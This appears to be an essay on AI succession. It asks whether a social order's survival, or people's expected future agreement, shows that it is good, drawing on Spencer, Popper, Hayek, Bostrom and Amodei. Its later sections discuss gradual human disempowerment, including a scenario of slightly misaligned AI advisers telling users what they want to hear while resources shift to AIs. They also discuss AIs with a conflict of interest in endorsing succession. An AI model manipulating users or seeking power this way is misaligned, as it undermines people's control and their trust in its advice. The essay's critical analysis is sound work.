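L Rudolf L's main illustration is a forest. A salesman offers to replace it with plastic plants greener than leaves and drones that sing better than birds. You say you like real plants because they grow, smell nice and have bugs living in them. The salesman promises plastic plants with more of each of those properties, and calls you backward for hesitating. L Rudolf L argues that nobody can list everything good about a forest, so a replacement built from a list will leave something out. An omission is even more likely with love or happiness.

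He makes the same point about attempts to define value scientifically. Some technologists say complexity is what really matters, but by one standard mathematical definition, random noise is the most complex thing possible. Others say entropy, which is greatest when everything has dispersed into a cloud of gas. Nobody wants either of these, so the definitions must have missed what their proponents cared about.

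This is a good argument against filling the universe with whatever maximizes a formula. It is weaker against careful successionists, who can say that a better forest wouldn't be plastic, but might have trees the size of redwoods, fireflies, and no ticks. They can also say that good successors would have rich and varied lives, with friendships and jokes, rather than just maximizing one number.

L Rudolf L's second reply doesn't depend on the successors being worse. He thinks people may protect themselves and their descendants without first proving that they are the best possible use of their atoms. If this is just a right to defend one's territory, it is risky for humans, because AIs with their own territory could claim the same right and might be better at defending it. A more familiar way to understand it is as the kind of attachment parents have to their child. Parents who could exchange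 their daughter for a happier and cleverer child would refuse, and nobody would ask them to show that she was the best child available, because their love for her is reason enough. If humanity may care about its own future in this way, then line 4 is false as a general rule, and people can refuse to be replaced while admitting that their replacements would have wonderful lives. They would still owe something to any AIs that could suffer, and L Rudolf L accepts that mistreating such beings would be a tragedy.

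This disagreement is about what is valuable, and none of the five lines is a prediction that succession is coming. If succession were certain but the successors felt nothing, line 2 would be false and the argument would fail, although Sutton's forecast could still come true.

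## How does technological inevitability differ from social evolution?

People who believe that all bad social orders eventually break down have a reasonable basis for trusting one that lasts. A society that has survived for centuries has presumably fed its people and kept most of them from rebelling, so its survival is some evidence in its favor. If that is right, a forecast that a social order will last is also some evidence that it will be good to live in.

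This reasoning draws on social evolution, the gradual change of institutions and values over generations. The term covers two very different theories. Herbert Spencer described progress toward an end state, whereas the Darwinian theory of cultural change has no end state and gives much less reason to trust whatever prevails.

### Spencer's law of progress

In *Progress* (1857), published two years before Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, Spencer proposed that planets, animals and societies all develop from the simple and uniform to the complex and varied. He explained this by saying that every cause has more than one effect, and each effect has several more. His clearest example is a tribe in which everyone makes his own weapons.

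1. One man turns out to be unusually good at making weapons.
2. The other hunters want the best weapons they can get, so they pay him to make theirs.
3. He improves with practice, while they lose the skill.
4. They have to pay him in something, such as mats or fishing gear, so barter begins, and the people who make those goods start to specialize too.

The same thing happens in other trades, and after many generations a tribe of hunters has become a nation with bakers and railway clerks, without anyone having planned it. Spencer concluded that progress is "not a thing within human control, but a beneficent necessity."

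Spencer's use of "beneficent" is surprising because he begins the essay by setting happiness aside. He complains that people count a change as progress only if it makes humans happier, and asks instead what progress is in itself. His answer is growing complexity. But a tax code can grow more complex without benefiting anyone, so he needs a separate argument to call progress beneficent.

Spencer described the endpoint of social evolution more fully in other works. According to Liberty Fund, he distinguished "militant" societies, in which leaders command and everyone else has to cooperate, from "industrial" ones, in which people with equal rights make voluntary agreements. He expected industrial societies to replace militant ones as war died out, though he thought a society could become militant again. In *Social Statics* (1851), he predicted that evil would disappear and that people would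 become perfect.

Other Victorians proposed similar ladders. The American anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan argued that societies climb from savagery through barbarism to civilization. These writers put their own kind of society near the top. Because Spencer had already decided where development was heading, he took the longer legs of Europeans as a sign that they had developed further than Aboriginal Australians.

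### Selection without a destination

In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson applied Darwin's reasoning to what people learn from one another.

1. People in a population do things differently, because of mistakes, accidents and deliberate experiments.
2. They learn from parents, teachers and friends, but not from everyone equally. They tend to copy what seems to work, what most people do, and what successful people do.
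3. Some practices help the people who follow them to survive, defeat their rivals or attract imitators, and those practices become more common.
4. The next generation starts from the new mix, and the process repeats.

In the nineteenth century the Nuer, cattle herders in what is now South Sudan, took a lot of land from their neighbors, the Dinka. Boyd and Richerson follow the anthropologist Raymond Kelly, who traced this partly to wedding customs. Nuer grooms owed their in-laws more cattle than Dinka grooms did, so Nuer families wanted bigger herds, and their kinship ties let them gather larger raiding parties. Nuer customs spread as the Nuer expanded, partly because they absorbed many of the Dinka. Nobody designed the wedding payments to help the Nuer win wars, and that effect didn't make the payments fair.

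Practices can also spread even if they lead people to have fewer children. Boyd and Richerson suggest that birth rates fell in modern societies partly because people who study through their twenties, and so have fewer children, often become teachers, managers and officials, whom others then copy. Since the outcome depends on whom people happen to admire, the theory doesn't imply that the decline will continue or that it is an improvement.

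Biological evolution has no destination either. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) points out that horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as our own species, without anything like general intelligence, and concludes that nobody has established its long-term survival value. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets a group of species against a single one, but it is a good answer to anyone who thinks evolution was always heading for minds like ours and must now be heading for better ones. Klotz also rightly separates survival value from moral value, since having existed longer doesn't give horseshoe crabs greater moral worth than people.

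### A trend is not a law

Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that even if societies have grown more complex for 10,000 years, as Spencer claimed, this is only a trend. A law holds wherever its conditions are met, so anyone can test it again in a new place, whereas a trend is a fact about one period of history. It can end within a decade even after lasting for centuries.

The website Farnam Street retells Popper's example of a caterpillar. You can't work out that a caterpillar will become a butterfly by watching only that caterpillar, however carefully. Biologists can predict the change because they have seen other caterpillars. We have only one human history to observe, and it is still unfinished.

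Forecasting is still possible. Demographers can predict roughly how many 70-year-olds there will be in 20 years, because those people are already 50 and death rates usually change slowly. Popper accepted predictions from a trend when the forecaster names the conditions that keep it going. He thought historicists failed because they couldn't imagine those conditions changing. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, held for decades, but only as long as companies kept finding new methods and paying for new factories.

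Technological determinists can partly answer Popper, because Dafoe's account of competition between states explains why the trend should continue. But that account holds only while rivals can't agree to stop, so it supports only the forecast that machines will take over most work if rivals keep competing. This is a weaker claim than that machines will take over most work no matter what anyone does.

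Popper also argued that nobody can predict a future that depends on knowledge people don't have yet. This is a weak objection to forecasts about machines, since someone can expect a robot plumber without knowing how to build one. It is a stronger objection to forecasts of a political order. A person in 1750 who foresaw factories would still have struggled to foresee unemployment insurance, because people worked out how to run it only after they had lived with factories.

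### How the theories compare

Technological inevitability resembles Spencer's theory in having an endpoint and the Darwinian theory in relying on competition.

| | Spencer's theory | Darwinian theory | Technological inevitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives the change? | Causes that multiply their effects, making societies more complex | Unequal copying, and groups that outlast or absorb others | Discoveries that build on one another, and competition that punishes refusal |
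| Is there an endpoint? | Yes, a peaceful society of free people | No | Yes, such as full automation |
| What can people choose? | They can hold progress back, but not give it a different destination | They choose what to try and whom to copy, and these choices are part of the process | They can change the timing and details, but not the result |
| What evidence would count? | The same stages, in the same order, in societies that had no contact | Records of which practices spread and which groups grew or died out | Independent inventions, and failed attempts to do without a technology |
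| What moral authority do supporters claim? | Later stages are better, because people in them are freer and happier | None from the theory itself, though some treat survival as a sign that a practice works | None from the forecast itself, though some say people should embrace the result |

Because the two theories disagree about endpoints, different evidence would prove them wrong. If a large country gave up automation and still prospered, undefeated, for 500 years, that would be a serious problem for technological inevitability but not for Boyd and Richerson's theory, which allows very different societies to exist side by side.

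A determinist could still use convergent evolution to argue that competition pushes every economy toward machines. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes independently because water presents the same problem to anything that swims fast, and competition could act on economies in a similar way. But convergence on a shape doesn't make it a final state, since ichthyosaurs had much the same shape as dolphins and died out about 90 million years ago.

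People's choices also matter more in the Darwinian theory. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, cites the military historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to a door that people choose whether to open, by inventing something, and then whether to go through. Dafoe would add that armed rivals may push a country through it. Roland and Dafoe can both be right, since this pressure is easier to resist in some situations than in others, and a theory of cultural change has to explain when people resist it.

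Selection between whole societies is also slow. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records from New Guinea to estimate how fast a custom could spread solely because groups without it broke up or died out. They concluded that this process couldn't explain changes that take less than 500 to 1,000 years. Customs spread much faster when people copy their neighbors, but then the result depends on what people decide to copy. So someone who expects a new political order by 2045 can't rely on centuries of trial and error to have removed the bad versions first.

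### Fittest and best

Spencer's moral theory was more careful than his reputation suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Spencer* describes him as a utilitarian, someone who judges conduct by the happiness it produces. It rejects Moore's charge that Spencer, who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", confused what is more evolved with what is good.

1. People come to approve of the kinds of action that give them pleasure.
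2. Children inherit these feelings of approval biologically.
3. Groups whose members respect one another's freedom cooperate better, so they are happier and tend to survive and spread.
4. Therefore, evolution gradually produces people who respect equal freedom, and their societies are happy ones.

The bridge premise is that happiness is good, which is much more plausible than the premise that survival is good. The argument's problems are factual. Step 2 is wrong because parents don't pass on learned habits in the way Spencer supposed. Children can still learn respect for freedom from the people around them, but then one generation of bad teaching could undo it. Step 3 is too optimistic, since empires that respected nobody's freedom have also spread.

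The encyclopedia's account of Spencer is perhaps too favorable as well. It links his harsh language mostly to a late polemic against socialism, but more than 30 years earlier, in *Social Statics*, he had written of people not "sufficiently complete to live" that "it is best they should die." He approved of private charity, so he wasn't asking anyone to be cruel, but he thought the state should not interfere with a process he expected to improve humanity.

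The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, attacked this kind of reasoning in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. He argued that "fittest" sounds like "best" but means only best suited to the conditions. If the northern hemisphere grew hot enough, only jungle creatures could live beside the Thames. If it cooled enough, the fittest plants there might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red, but surviving the cold would not make them better than oak trees.

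Huxley accepted that moral feelings evolved, but so did immoral ones, and "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." Knowing how both kinds of feeling arose gives us no new reason to prefer one. He thought ethical progress means combating the struggle for existence by helping as many people as possible become fit to survive.

Spencer replied that he had never thought the fittest were the best, and that humans place an "ethical check" on the struggle for existence. He and Huxley disagreed less than their quarrel suggests, since both wanted people to restrain the strong. Spencer expected evolution to help, while Huxley thought people would have to keep working against it, as a gardener has to keep weeding.

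In *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893), Stephen worried that humanity might lose if it fights the rest of nature. The American philosopher John Dewey was more hopeful, holding in *Evolution and Ethics* (1898) that society is itself part of the environment people must fit. In a town where everyone avoids cheats, honest shopkeepers do well, so the fittest people there may also be the best. But this holds only if people in the town already reward the right things. In a town run by gangsters, the fittest shopkeeper is the one who pays protection money and keeps quiet. Dewey's argument gives people a good reason to improve the conditions of competition, but no reason to trust its results before they do.

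### Do economies choose our values?

In 1982 the historian Ian Morris, then a student on an archaeological dig in northern Greece, met an old farmer riding a donkey while his wife walked beside him under a heavy sack. Someone asked why she wasn't riding, and the farmer answered that she didn't have a donkey.

Morris tells the story in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) because neither of them seemed to find the arrangement unfair. He attributes the difference between their values and his own to how societies get their energy.

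1. The source of energy limits how many people can live together and how they can organize their work.
2. Some forms of organization work better than others with each source.
3. Societies whose values support the better forms do well, and other values fade.

Morris argues that each age "gets the thought it needs." Foragers move around and own little, so they tolerate very little hierarchy. Farming societies need people to do hard, repetitive work on land that often belongs to someone else, and they tend to accept kings, landlords and the authority of husbands. Economies that run on coal and oil need educated workers and large markets, and their members usually favor democracy and equality between the sexes.

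If Morris is right, AI could change people's values as thoroughly as coal did. People living in 2150 under oligarchs who own the machines might find oligarchy natural. Would their acceptance make it right?

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, whose reply appears in the same book, distinguishes the values people hold, which Morris's evidence is about, from the values they ought to hold. She also argues that values influence behavior only because people think they are true. If the farmer's wife had believed that she was walking only because male authority suited an economy based on plows, she would have had good reason to ask to ride the donkey. Korsgaard suggests that people may have some tendency to find real moral values, but that power and ideology easily distort it.

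Morris denies that there are real values beyond the ones people hold, except for a core that all humans share biologically, such as a concern for fairness, which each society interprets differently. Korsgaard disagrees, but an endpoint argument fails whichever of them is right. People in 2150 could be mistaken about oligarchy if Korsgaard is right. If Morris is right, their values will suit their economy as ours suit our own, so nobody today has a reason to adopt theirs early. Morris's theory is also incomplete, because people sometimes change their values through argument while their source of energy stays the same.

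### What people learn from living under an institution

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best case for treating a rule's survival as evidence of its value. In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988) he argued that nobody invented the rules of property, contract and honest dealing after working out their benefits. Groups that happened to follow them grew, attracted outsiders and displaced other groups. The rules therefore contain knowledge that no individual has, and a clever reformer who sees no point in one of them may be overlooking its benefits.

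The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives an example from cooking in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon spend days scraping, grating, washing and boiling bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. A cook who only boiled it would notice nothing wrong, because boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness. But the remaining poison does its damage over years, so anyone who dismissed the extra work as superstition would have harmed their own family. The Portuguese took manioc to West Africa without the method, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem in parts of Africa.

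Hayek wrote that he did not claim that surviving traditions are necessarily good, any more than he claimed that cockroaches have moral value because they have lasted so long. His bridge premise was that people should not cause mass poverty and death, and his factual claim was that abandoning the rules of the market would do so. One can dispute the factual claim, but it is the right kind of claim to combine with a moral premise.

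Survival is weaker evidence than Hayek's admirers sometimes suppose, because a practice can last while hurting the people who follow it. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for about a thousand years, though it was agonizing and crippled many women. Parents who stopped on their own would have ruined their daughter's chances of marriage, so nearly everyone continued. Reformers broke the pattern partly by persuading groups of families to promise not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In many places the custom then vanished within a generation.

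We know foot-binding was bad because women who went through it could say so and doctors could examine their feet. We know the manioc method is good because people who use it stay healthy. In both cases, the useful evidence comes from how the practice affects people's lives. The practice's survival matters mainly because it gives people time to learn those effects.

A predicted AI order has no track record, because nobody has lived, grown old or raised children in a fully automated economy. Barnett and colleagues may be right that it will be wonderful, but they have to argue from what they expect it to contain. They can't rely on the experience that supports institutions people have tried, even if both kinds of order win out over the alternatives.

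Every institution was new once, and nobody would have started a democracy if they had needed to see one first, as a defender of full automation might point out. A lack of testing is therefore a reason to try something in a way that people can reverse, not to reject it forever. Popper recommended small reforms because people can see what each one does and undo it if it goes badly. A city could let machines run its buses for five years and then decide whether to continue. A worldwide, permanent order doesn't allow this, since people would learn how it works out only after they had lost the power to change it.

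Survival is also weaker evidence that a social order is good when nothing can replace that order. A bakery that stays open for 50 years while customers are free to go elsewhere is probably a good bakery. If the owner then burns down every other bakery in the country, another 50 years in business is very little evidence that the bread is good. Similarly, an AI order that eliminated all its rivals might last for 10,000 years simply because nobody could replace it.

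### When production no longer needs people

A society's survival has been some guide to its people's welfare because societies needed healthy people. A king whose farmers starved had no grain, and generals with sick soldiers lost battles. But it was often a poor guide. Skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and sicker than the foragers before them, but farming fed more people per acre, so farmers came to outnumber foragers. The connection between survival and welfare could become far weaker if machines do the farming and fighting.

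In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom imagined an extreme future in which minds run on computers and can copy themselves, and asked which kinds of minds would become most common.

1. People enjoy music, jokes and play partly because these once helped their ancestors, for example by showing a possible mate that they were healthy and clever.
2. Computer minds could test one another's abilities directly, so showing off would be a waste of time.
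3. Minds that did nothing but work would then grow and copy themselves faster than minds that stopped to enjoy things.
4. Eventually the minds that only worked would own almost everything, and they might not even be conscious.

Small differences would be enough because they compound, as differences in wealth do in Trammell and Patel's forecast. If two groups start with equal wealth, and the first group's wealth grows at 5 percent a year while the second spends more on parties and its wealth grows at 4 percent, the second group will own less than 1 percent of the total after 500 years.

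The party-goers would still be far richer than when they started. They would be in trouble only if the minds that only work took their property or outbid them for things in fixed supply, such as land and sunlight. So the argument needs a further premise, that minds with a huge advantage will eventually use it against the rest. Bostrom presented the scenario as a possibility, not a prediction. He thought the surest protection was a "singleton", a single authority at the highest level, such as a democratic world government, that could tax or restrain the minds that only work. People would then again control which kinds of minds win out. But a singleton would have no rivals, so a bad one might be impossible to replace.

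A less exotic version doesn't require AI systems to have ambitions of their own. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could gradually lose influence as machines become better at producing goods, making decisions, creating art and keeping people company. Employers, governments and audiences would each have ordinary reasons to choose the machine. Garfinkel worried that governments would stop listening to people whose work they no longer needed, and the paper extends this worry to culture. Until now, ideas have needed people to carry them, so a movement that persuaded all its followers to stop eating would soon die out. If AI systems create most of the culture and pass it on to one another, ideas that are terrible for people could keep spreading.

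*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed reply, accepts the point about culture but doubts that all humans would lose power. Income would go to the owners of capital, as Trammell and Patel also expect, and those owners are human. People with money decide what culture gets an audience, even if machines make all of it. The leaders of a few countries and AI companies would also have honest, brilliant AI advisers to warn them, so it is unclear why they would compete so hard that they lost everything. The reply guesses that all humans losing power even though AI does what people intend is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people intend.

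This argument is persuasive about the people at the top if they can keep legal control of their capital, which Beren and Zvi Mowshowitz doubt. But if a few hundred families keep their power and eight billion people lose theirs, survival stops tracking the welfare of nearly everyone, even if humanity as a whole is still in charge.

The reply's best point is that people who let AI manipulate them will be visibly miserable, and others will copy those who flourish. Smoking declined in a similar way, from about 42 percent of American adults in 1965 to about 11 percent now. But that took more than half a century, and it needed researchers whom the tobacco companies couldn't silence. Copying others will protect us from harmful AI only if we can still find out who is flourishing.

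Jedlička has a different complaint, that these scenarios leave out conflict. In them, each loss of human influence makes the next loss easier, and nothing pushes the other way. Jedlička quotes Kulveit and colleagues' phrase "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives" as a sign of the problem. But people form movements, elect new governments and turn against products they used to love. Jedlička even expects that the biggest disruption could come before advanced AI arrives, from people reacting to its approach.

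Resistance is likely, but it also has to succeed, and Garfinkel's point that automation makes strikes less effective applies here too. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest while employers and armies still need people, and it weakens as that need declines.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also describes how even the owners might give up their power without resisting. In this scenario, about 20 AI companies compete for customers in several rival blocs. Their AI systems are slightly misaligned, meaning they pursue some goals nobody wanted, but people who use them get ahead of people who don't. The users come to believe whatever makes them comfortable with relying on these systems. They decide that AIs deserve a growing share of the world's resources, that what happens in 20 years isn't their concern, and that anyone who warns them is a snob. Most of them choose AI advisers that agree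 with them. A minority keeps using honest advisers, but its share of the world's wealth shrinks every year.

The reply calls this scenario only "maybe" plausible. That seems fair, because the scenario requires misalignment bad enough to deprive people of the future but mild enough that millions of AI researchers never fix it. If it did happen, the new order would have beaten its rivals and won the approval of most people living under it, even though they were handing over their resources for purposes they would, on reflection, think worthless.

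## Is expected future agreement evidence about what is right?

People's approval of the order they live under is sometimes evidence that it is right, though they can be mistaken, as the contented users of slightly misaligned AI would be. Most Europeans accepted slavery in 1700, but almost everyone rejects it today. Michigan Today's *The right side of history*, an article about historians and moral judgment, describes a "near-unanimous consensus" that abolishing American slavery was good. If a planter in 1780 had learned what people would think now, he should have taken it as a sign that he might be wrong.

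The planter's case suggests a better endpoint argument than any that equates winning with being good. A geologist in 1920 who learned that nearly every geologist in 1980 would accept continental drift should have taken the theory more seriously, even without seeing their evidence. Their agreement wouldn't make the continents move, but it would be a good sign that they do. Applied to AI, the reasoning goes like this:

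1. Nearly everyone will eventually agree that a fully automated economy is just.
2. People are more likely to reach that agreement if such an economy is just than if it isn't.
3. Therefore, the expected agreement is some evidence that a fully automated economy is just.

Line 2 is the bridge premise, and whether it is true depends on why people will agree. Moore's open question argument doesn't apply to it, because the premise doesn't define "just" as whatever people will accept.

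Accusing an opponent of being on the wrong side of history is often just a more dramatic way of saying that the opponent is wrong. According to *The Right Side of History and Higher-Order Evidence* (2018), the phrase can also be an appeal to higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well people have judged their other evidence. A doctor gets such evidence when she learns that three colleagues read the same X-ray differently. The paper models the appeal to history as a kind of imaginary election, and how informative an election's result is depends on how well its voters judge. *Making Sense of the Right Side of History* (2022) holds that the argument fails even if its defenders don't assume that history has a direction of its own.

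### How much agreement can show

Suppose you are 40 percent confident that a predicted order would be just. Among 100 possible orders that look the same to you, you would expect 40 to be just and 60 to be unjust. Suppose also that people would come to agree that an order is just for 60 percent of the just orders and 20 percent of the unjust ones. They would then approve of 24 just orders and 12 unjust ones. Since 24 of the 36 approved orders are just, learning that people will agree should raise your confidence to about 67 percent. Rates of 30 percent and 10 percent would give the same answer, because only the ratio of the two rates matters.

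Now suppose that whoever runs the order also controls the schools and the news, and can win approval 60 percent of the time whether or not the order is just. Out of every 100 orders, people then approve of 24 just ones and 36 unjust ones, so their approval should leave your confidence that the order is just at 40 percent. The same is true if people approve because dissenters have lost their property or died out.

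Agreement can even be evidence that a social order is unjust. Unjust rulers have more to hide, so they may work harder at propaganda. Suppose you are 40 percent confident that an order is just, and people would approve of 30 percent of just orders and 60 percent of unjust ones. Learning that people would approve of this order should lower your confidence to 25 percent. In 2002 Iraq's government announced that every voter had backed Saddam Hussein in a referendum, but the result improved few foreigners' opinion of him.

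Believing in technological inevitability makes it harder to treat expected future agreement as evidence that full automation is just. If competition will make people accept full automation whatever they think of it, they would accept it even if it were unjust, so their acceptance is no evidence that it is just. Forecasters can be very sure that people will agree and still treat this as evidence, but only if they expect people to agree at least partly because full automation is just.

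A forecast of agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement itself. In the example where agreement raises your confidence to 67 percent, a lack of agreement would lower it to 25 percent. If you are only 70 percent sure that people will agree, and your reasons for expecting it have no other bearing on justice, your confidence should be about 54 percent.

Forecasts of moral opinion are often wrong. A sensible forecaster in 1700, knowing that people had kept slaves for thousands of years, would probably have expected them to go on accepting it. If expected future agreement is evidence about what is right, that forecast would have been evidence that slavery was right. Slavery looks like a good example for the argument today because we already know how opinion changed.

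### Why people turned against slavery

The simplest explanation of abolition, given by the philosopher Michael Huemer, is that slavery ended because it was unjust. He points out that people also turned against torture, conquest, racial segregation and the exclusion of women from voting. He argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence for so many opinions to move in the same direction unless people were gradually overcoming their biases and discovering moral truths.

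But Hassan points out in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* that people can come to agree for reasons unrelated to truth. Danish nobles adopted Christianity in the tenth century partly because Germany threatened them and Christians were rich. Non-Muslims under Islamic rule paid a special tax that they could avoid by converting. Hassan also describes an experiment in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif showed people a spot of light that seemed to move in a dark room. Their accounts of the movement differed widely at first but grew similar once they had to describe it in front of one another, even though the light never moved.

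In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Hopster (2019) replies to Huemer that the changes weren't separate. Campaigners for women's rights borrowed arguments from campaigners for racial equality, and colonies that wanted independence learned from India. Countries negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights at the United Nations, after a war that had shocked most of them.

Suppose three societies independently conclude that a practice is wrong, and each is three times as likely to conclude this if the practice is wrong as if it isn't. Someone who began 40 percent confident that it is wrong should become about 95 percent confident. But if two of the societies copied the first, that person should be only about 67 percent confident. Hopster's reply therefore makes worldwide agreement weaker evidence than it looks, but still some evidence, because people who borrow an argument may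 also have checked it.

Hopster also cites historical work by Nigel Pleasants, who argues that abolitionists succeeded when they did because wage labor had given employers a workable alternative to slavery. People had disputed the morality of slavery long before the movement gained momentum.

Even if economics caused the change, moral judgment may have played a large part, because a change in people's interests can remove a bias. Suppose a judge owns shares in a company and keeps ruling in its favor, then sells the shares and rules against it. The sale explains why she changed her mind, and it also gives us reason to trust her new opinion more than her old one. Wage labor may similarly have made it easier for people to admit that slavery was wrong. Full automation could have the opposite effect, because if everyone lives on payments from the owners of the machines, everyone has a reason to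 think well of the owners.

Sometimes a change in circumstances changes what is right. *Predicting Future Morality* discusses the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that changing circumstances explain recent moral change better than improved reasoning does, and gives the sexual revolution that followed the contraceptive pill as an example. Perhaps strict rules about sex made some sense when sex could easily lead to pregnancy, and made less sense once the pill was available. If so, neither generation was mistaken, and the later generation's view would have been poor advice for the earlier one. People in a fully automated economy might similarly be right to stop expecting adults to earn their living, although it would be a mistake to stop expecting it now.

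There is still good reason to think moral argument has some influence of its own. A contributor to the discussion *moral bias and corrective practices* disputes the claim that a group's treatment improves only when its members resist in large numbers. Children and animals can't organize mass resistance, yet many countries have laws protecting them. The contributor calls moral deliberation an "asymmetric" weapon because it works better for true claims than for false ones, while propaganda works about equally well for both. If this is right, agreement reached through open argument is the kind that can raise your confidence in a claim from 40 to 67 percent.

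It also matters who agrees. Hopster notes that moral opinion tends to shift when previously excluded people join the discussion. In 1789 Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published an account of slavery. People harmed by an unjust practice are much harder to persuade that it is acceptable than people who profit from it, so today's agreement that slavery was wrong, which includes the descendants of the enslaved, is unusually good evidence. But someone who read Equiano in 1789 had little need for a forecast of twenty-first-century opinion, because the book already contained the reasons that would persuade later readers.

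Hopster uses this history to argue against moral realism, the view that moral truths hold regardless of what anyone thinks. The argument from future agreement can work without realism. If what is right depends on what people would accept after learning the facts and thinking carefully, then future agreement is good evidence of what is right when future people have done both, but poor evidence when they have heard only one side.

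### Amodei on where shared intuitions lead

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has described how people might come to agree for good reasons. In the closing pages of his 2024 essay, Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, begins with judgments that few people reject:

1. Children shouldn't die of diseases that we can prevent, and everyone's children deserve this protection equally.
2. People who hurt others without need should face punishment, and the punishments should be consistent.
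3. People should have autonomy and responsibility over their own lives.
4. Taken to their logical conclusion, these intuitions lead to the rule of law, democracy and Enlightenment values.

He writes that humanity was already headed there, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency." AI could help it get there sooner.

If people really do reach democracy by these steps, their agreement is some evidence that it is right, because each step is an argument that anyone can examine. But Amodei's list leaves out equally common intuitions, such as loyalty to one's own people, respect for authority and disgust at outsiders. People have reasoned from these to terrible conclusions through small steps that seemed natural. Amodei replies that fairness and cooperation build on themselves in a way that destructive impulses often don't. He illustrates this with Iain M. Banks's novel *The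 Player of Games*, in which a visitor from a free society defeats a cruel emperor at the empire's own game. The novel illustrates the claim well but is poor evidence for it, because Banks chose the outcome.

Earlier in the same essay, Amodei is far less hopeful. He expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty, but sees no strong reason to think it will "preferentially or structurally advance democracy and peace". AI could help both sides in a conflict, and autocrats could use it for propaganda and surveillance. He recalls that American policymakers once expected trade to make China more liberal, but it didn't. He writes that the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely", and that people who want it will have to fight for it. AI might favor democracy everywhere, but only if democracies control the most powerful systems.

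The two passages are consistent. People who can argue freely might tend toward democracy, while AI gives some governments the means to stop them from arguing freely. In that case, what people agree on in 2100 will depend partly on who controlled the best AI in 2030, so their agreement is much weaker evidence of what is right.

Amodei's plan for spreading democracy raises the same difficulty. A coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support its strategy. This may be good policy, but if a government holds elections because it wants medicines and protection, its conversion is no better evidence about what is right than the Danish nobles' was. Another part of the plan would produce more informative agreement. Amodei hopes AI can give people in autocracies information their rulers can't block, and people who choose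 democracy after hearing both sides have at least had a chance to choose something else.

None of this weakens the case for democracy, because Amodei supports it for reasons of fairness and autonomy, which already apply today. He later wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the arrival of powerful AI is a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", but that it is deeply unclear whether our institutions are mature enough for it. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that his central demand is for democracies to use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic opponents. This suggests he doesn't think they are sure to stay democratic.

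### Are later values better values?

Future people's values are not trustworthy simply because they come later. Patel made this point in his interview with Sutton, who thinks succession is inevitable. Patel's example of a future generation of Nazis shows that even our own descendants could have values we would be right to fear.

Patel then compared building AI to raising children. He said parents shouldn't plan for their son to become president and their daughter to run Intel, but they can try to give both of them values that would make them behave decently if they ever held power. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said parents can still teach their children to be honest and to refuse to help with harmful things. Sutton accepted that people try to do this, but said children will still develop values that "seem strange to their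 parents and their grandparents."

Sutton is right about that, but the strangeness of future values doesn't show whether they are better or worse than ours. A slave owner in 1780 would have found his great-great-grandchildren's values strange, though they were better than his, and a German liberal of 1890 would also have found the Nazi values his grandchildren were taught at school in 1938 strange.

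A comment titled *moral progress vs the simple passage of time* makes a similar point about a single life. It replies to a writer who cares what a future version of himself, having learned and reflected more, would think of his present choices. The commenter warns that a future self might have been brainwashed or misled by biased propaganda, but thinks this is unlikely and that deferring to one's future self is probably reasonable. That seems right for most people, because they keep learning and nobody is spending large sums to deceive them in particular. We can't assume the same about people who will grow up with AI tutors, since the companies that build them may have strong views about what pupils should believe.

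### Agreement among AI systems

Suppose that in 2045 a million AI systems all say that succession would be just. Since they know more than any human, a person might treat their agreement as overwhelming evidence.

If all million AIs are copies of one model, the agreement of the other 999,999 adds no evidence to the first one's answer. Agreement between models from different companies is stronger evidence, but these models still learn from much of the same human writing, so they can repeat the same errors. The companies also train their models to give the kinds of answers they want. If a company trains its model to approve of succession, the model will approve whether or not succession is just, so its approval should leave your confidence at 40 percent. The same is true of a model trained to condemn succession. An AI that stands to gain power from succession also has a conflict of interest,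 like the judge who still has her shares.

Agreement among AI systems would be stronger evidence if models with very different training reached it, and if their developers hadn't rewarded them for that conclusion. It would help most if the AIs gave reasons that people could check. People can trust an AI's mathematical proof because a separate program can verify every line, but ethics has no comparable check. Hassan, following the philosopher J. L. Mackie, observes that scientists who disagree usually agree on which experiment would settle the question, while people with deep moral disagreements often don't agree on what would count as settling them.

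An AI could still teach people something about morality without anyone having to take its word. Hopster borrows an example from the philosopher Victor Kumar about a dog owner who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat. A friend asks what the difference is, and the owner has to find one or change his mind, just as he would if an AI had asked.

### Progress by whose standards?

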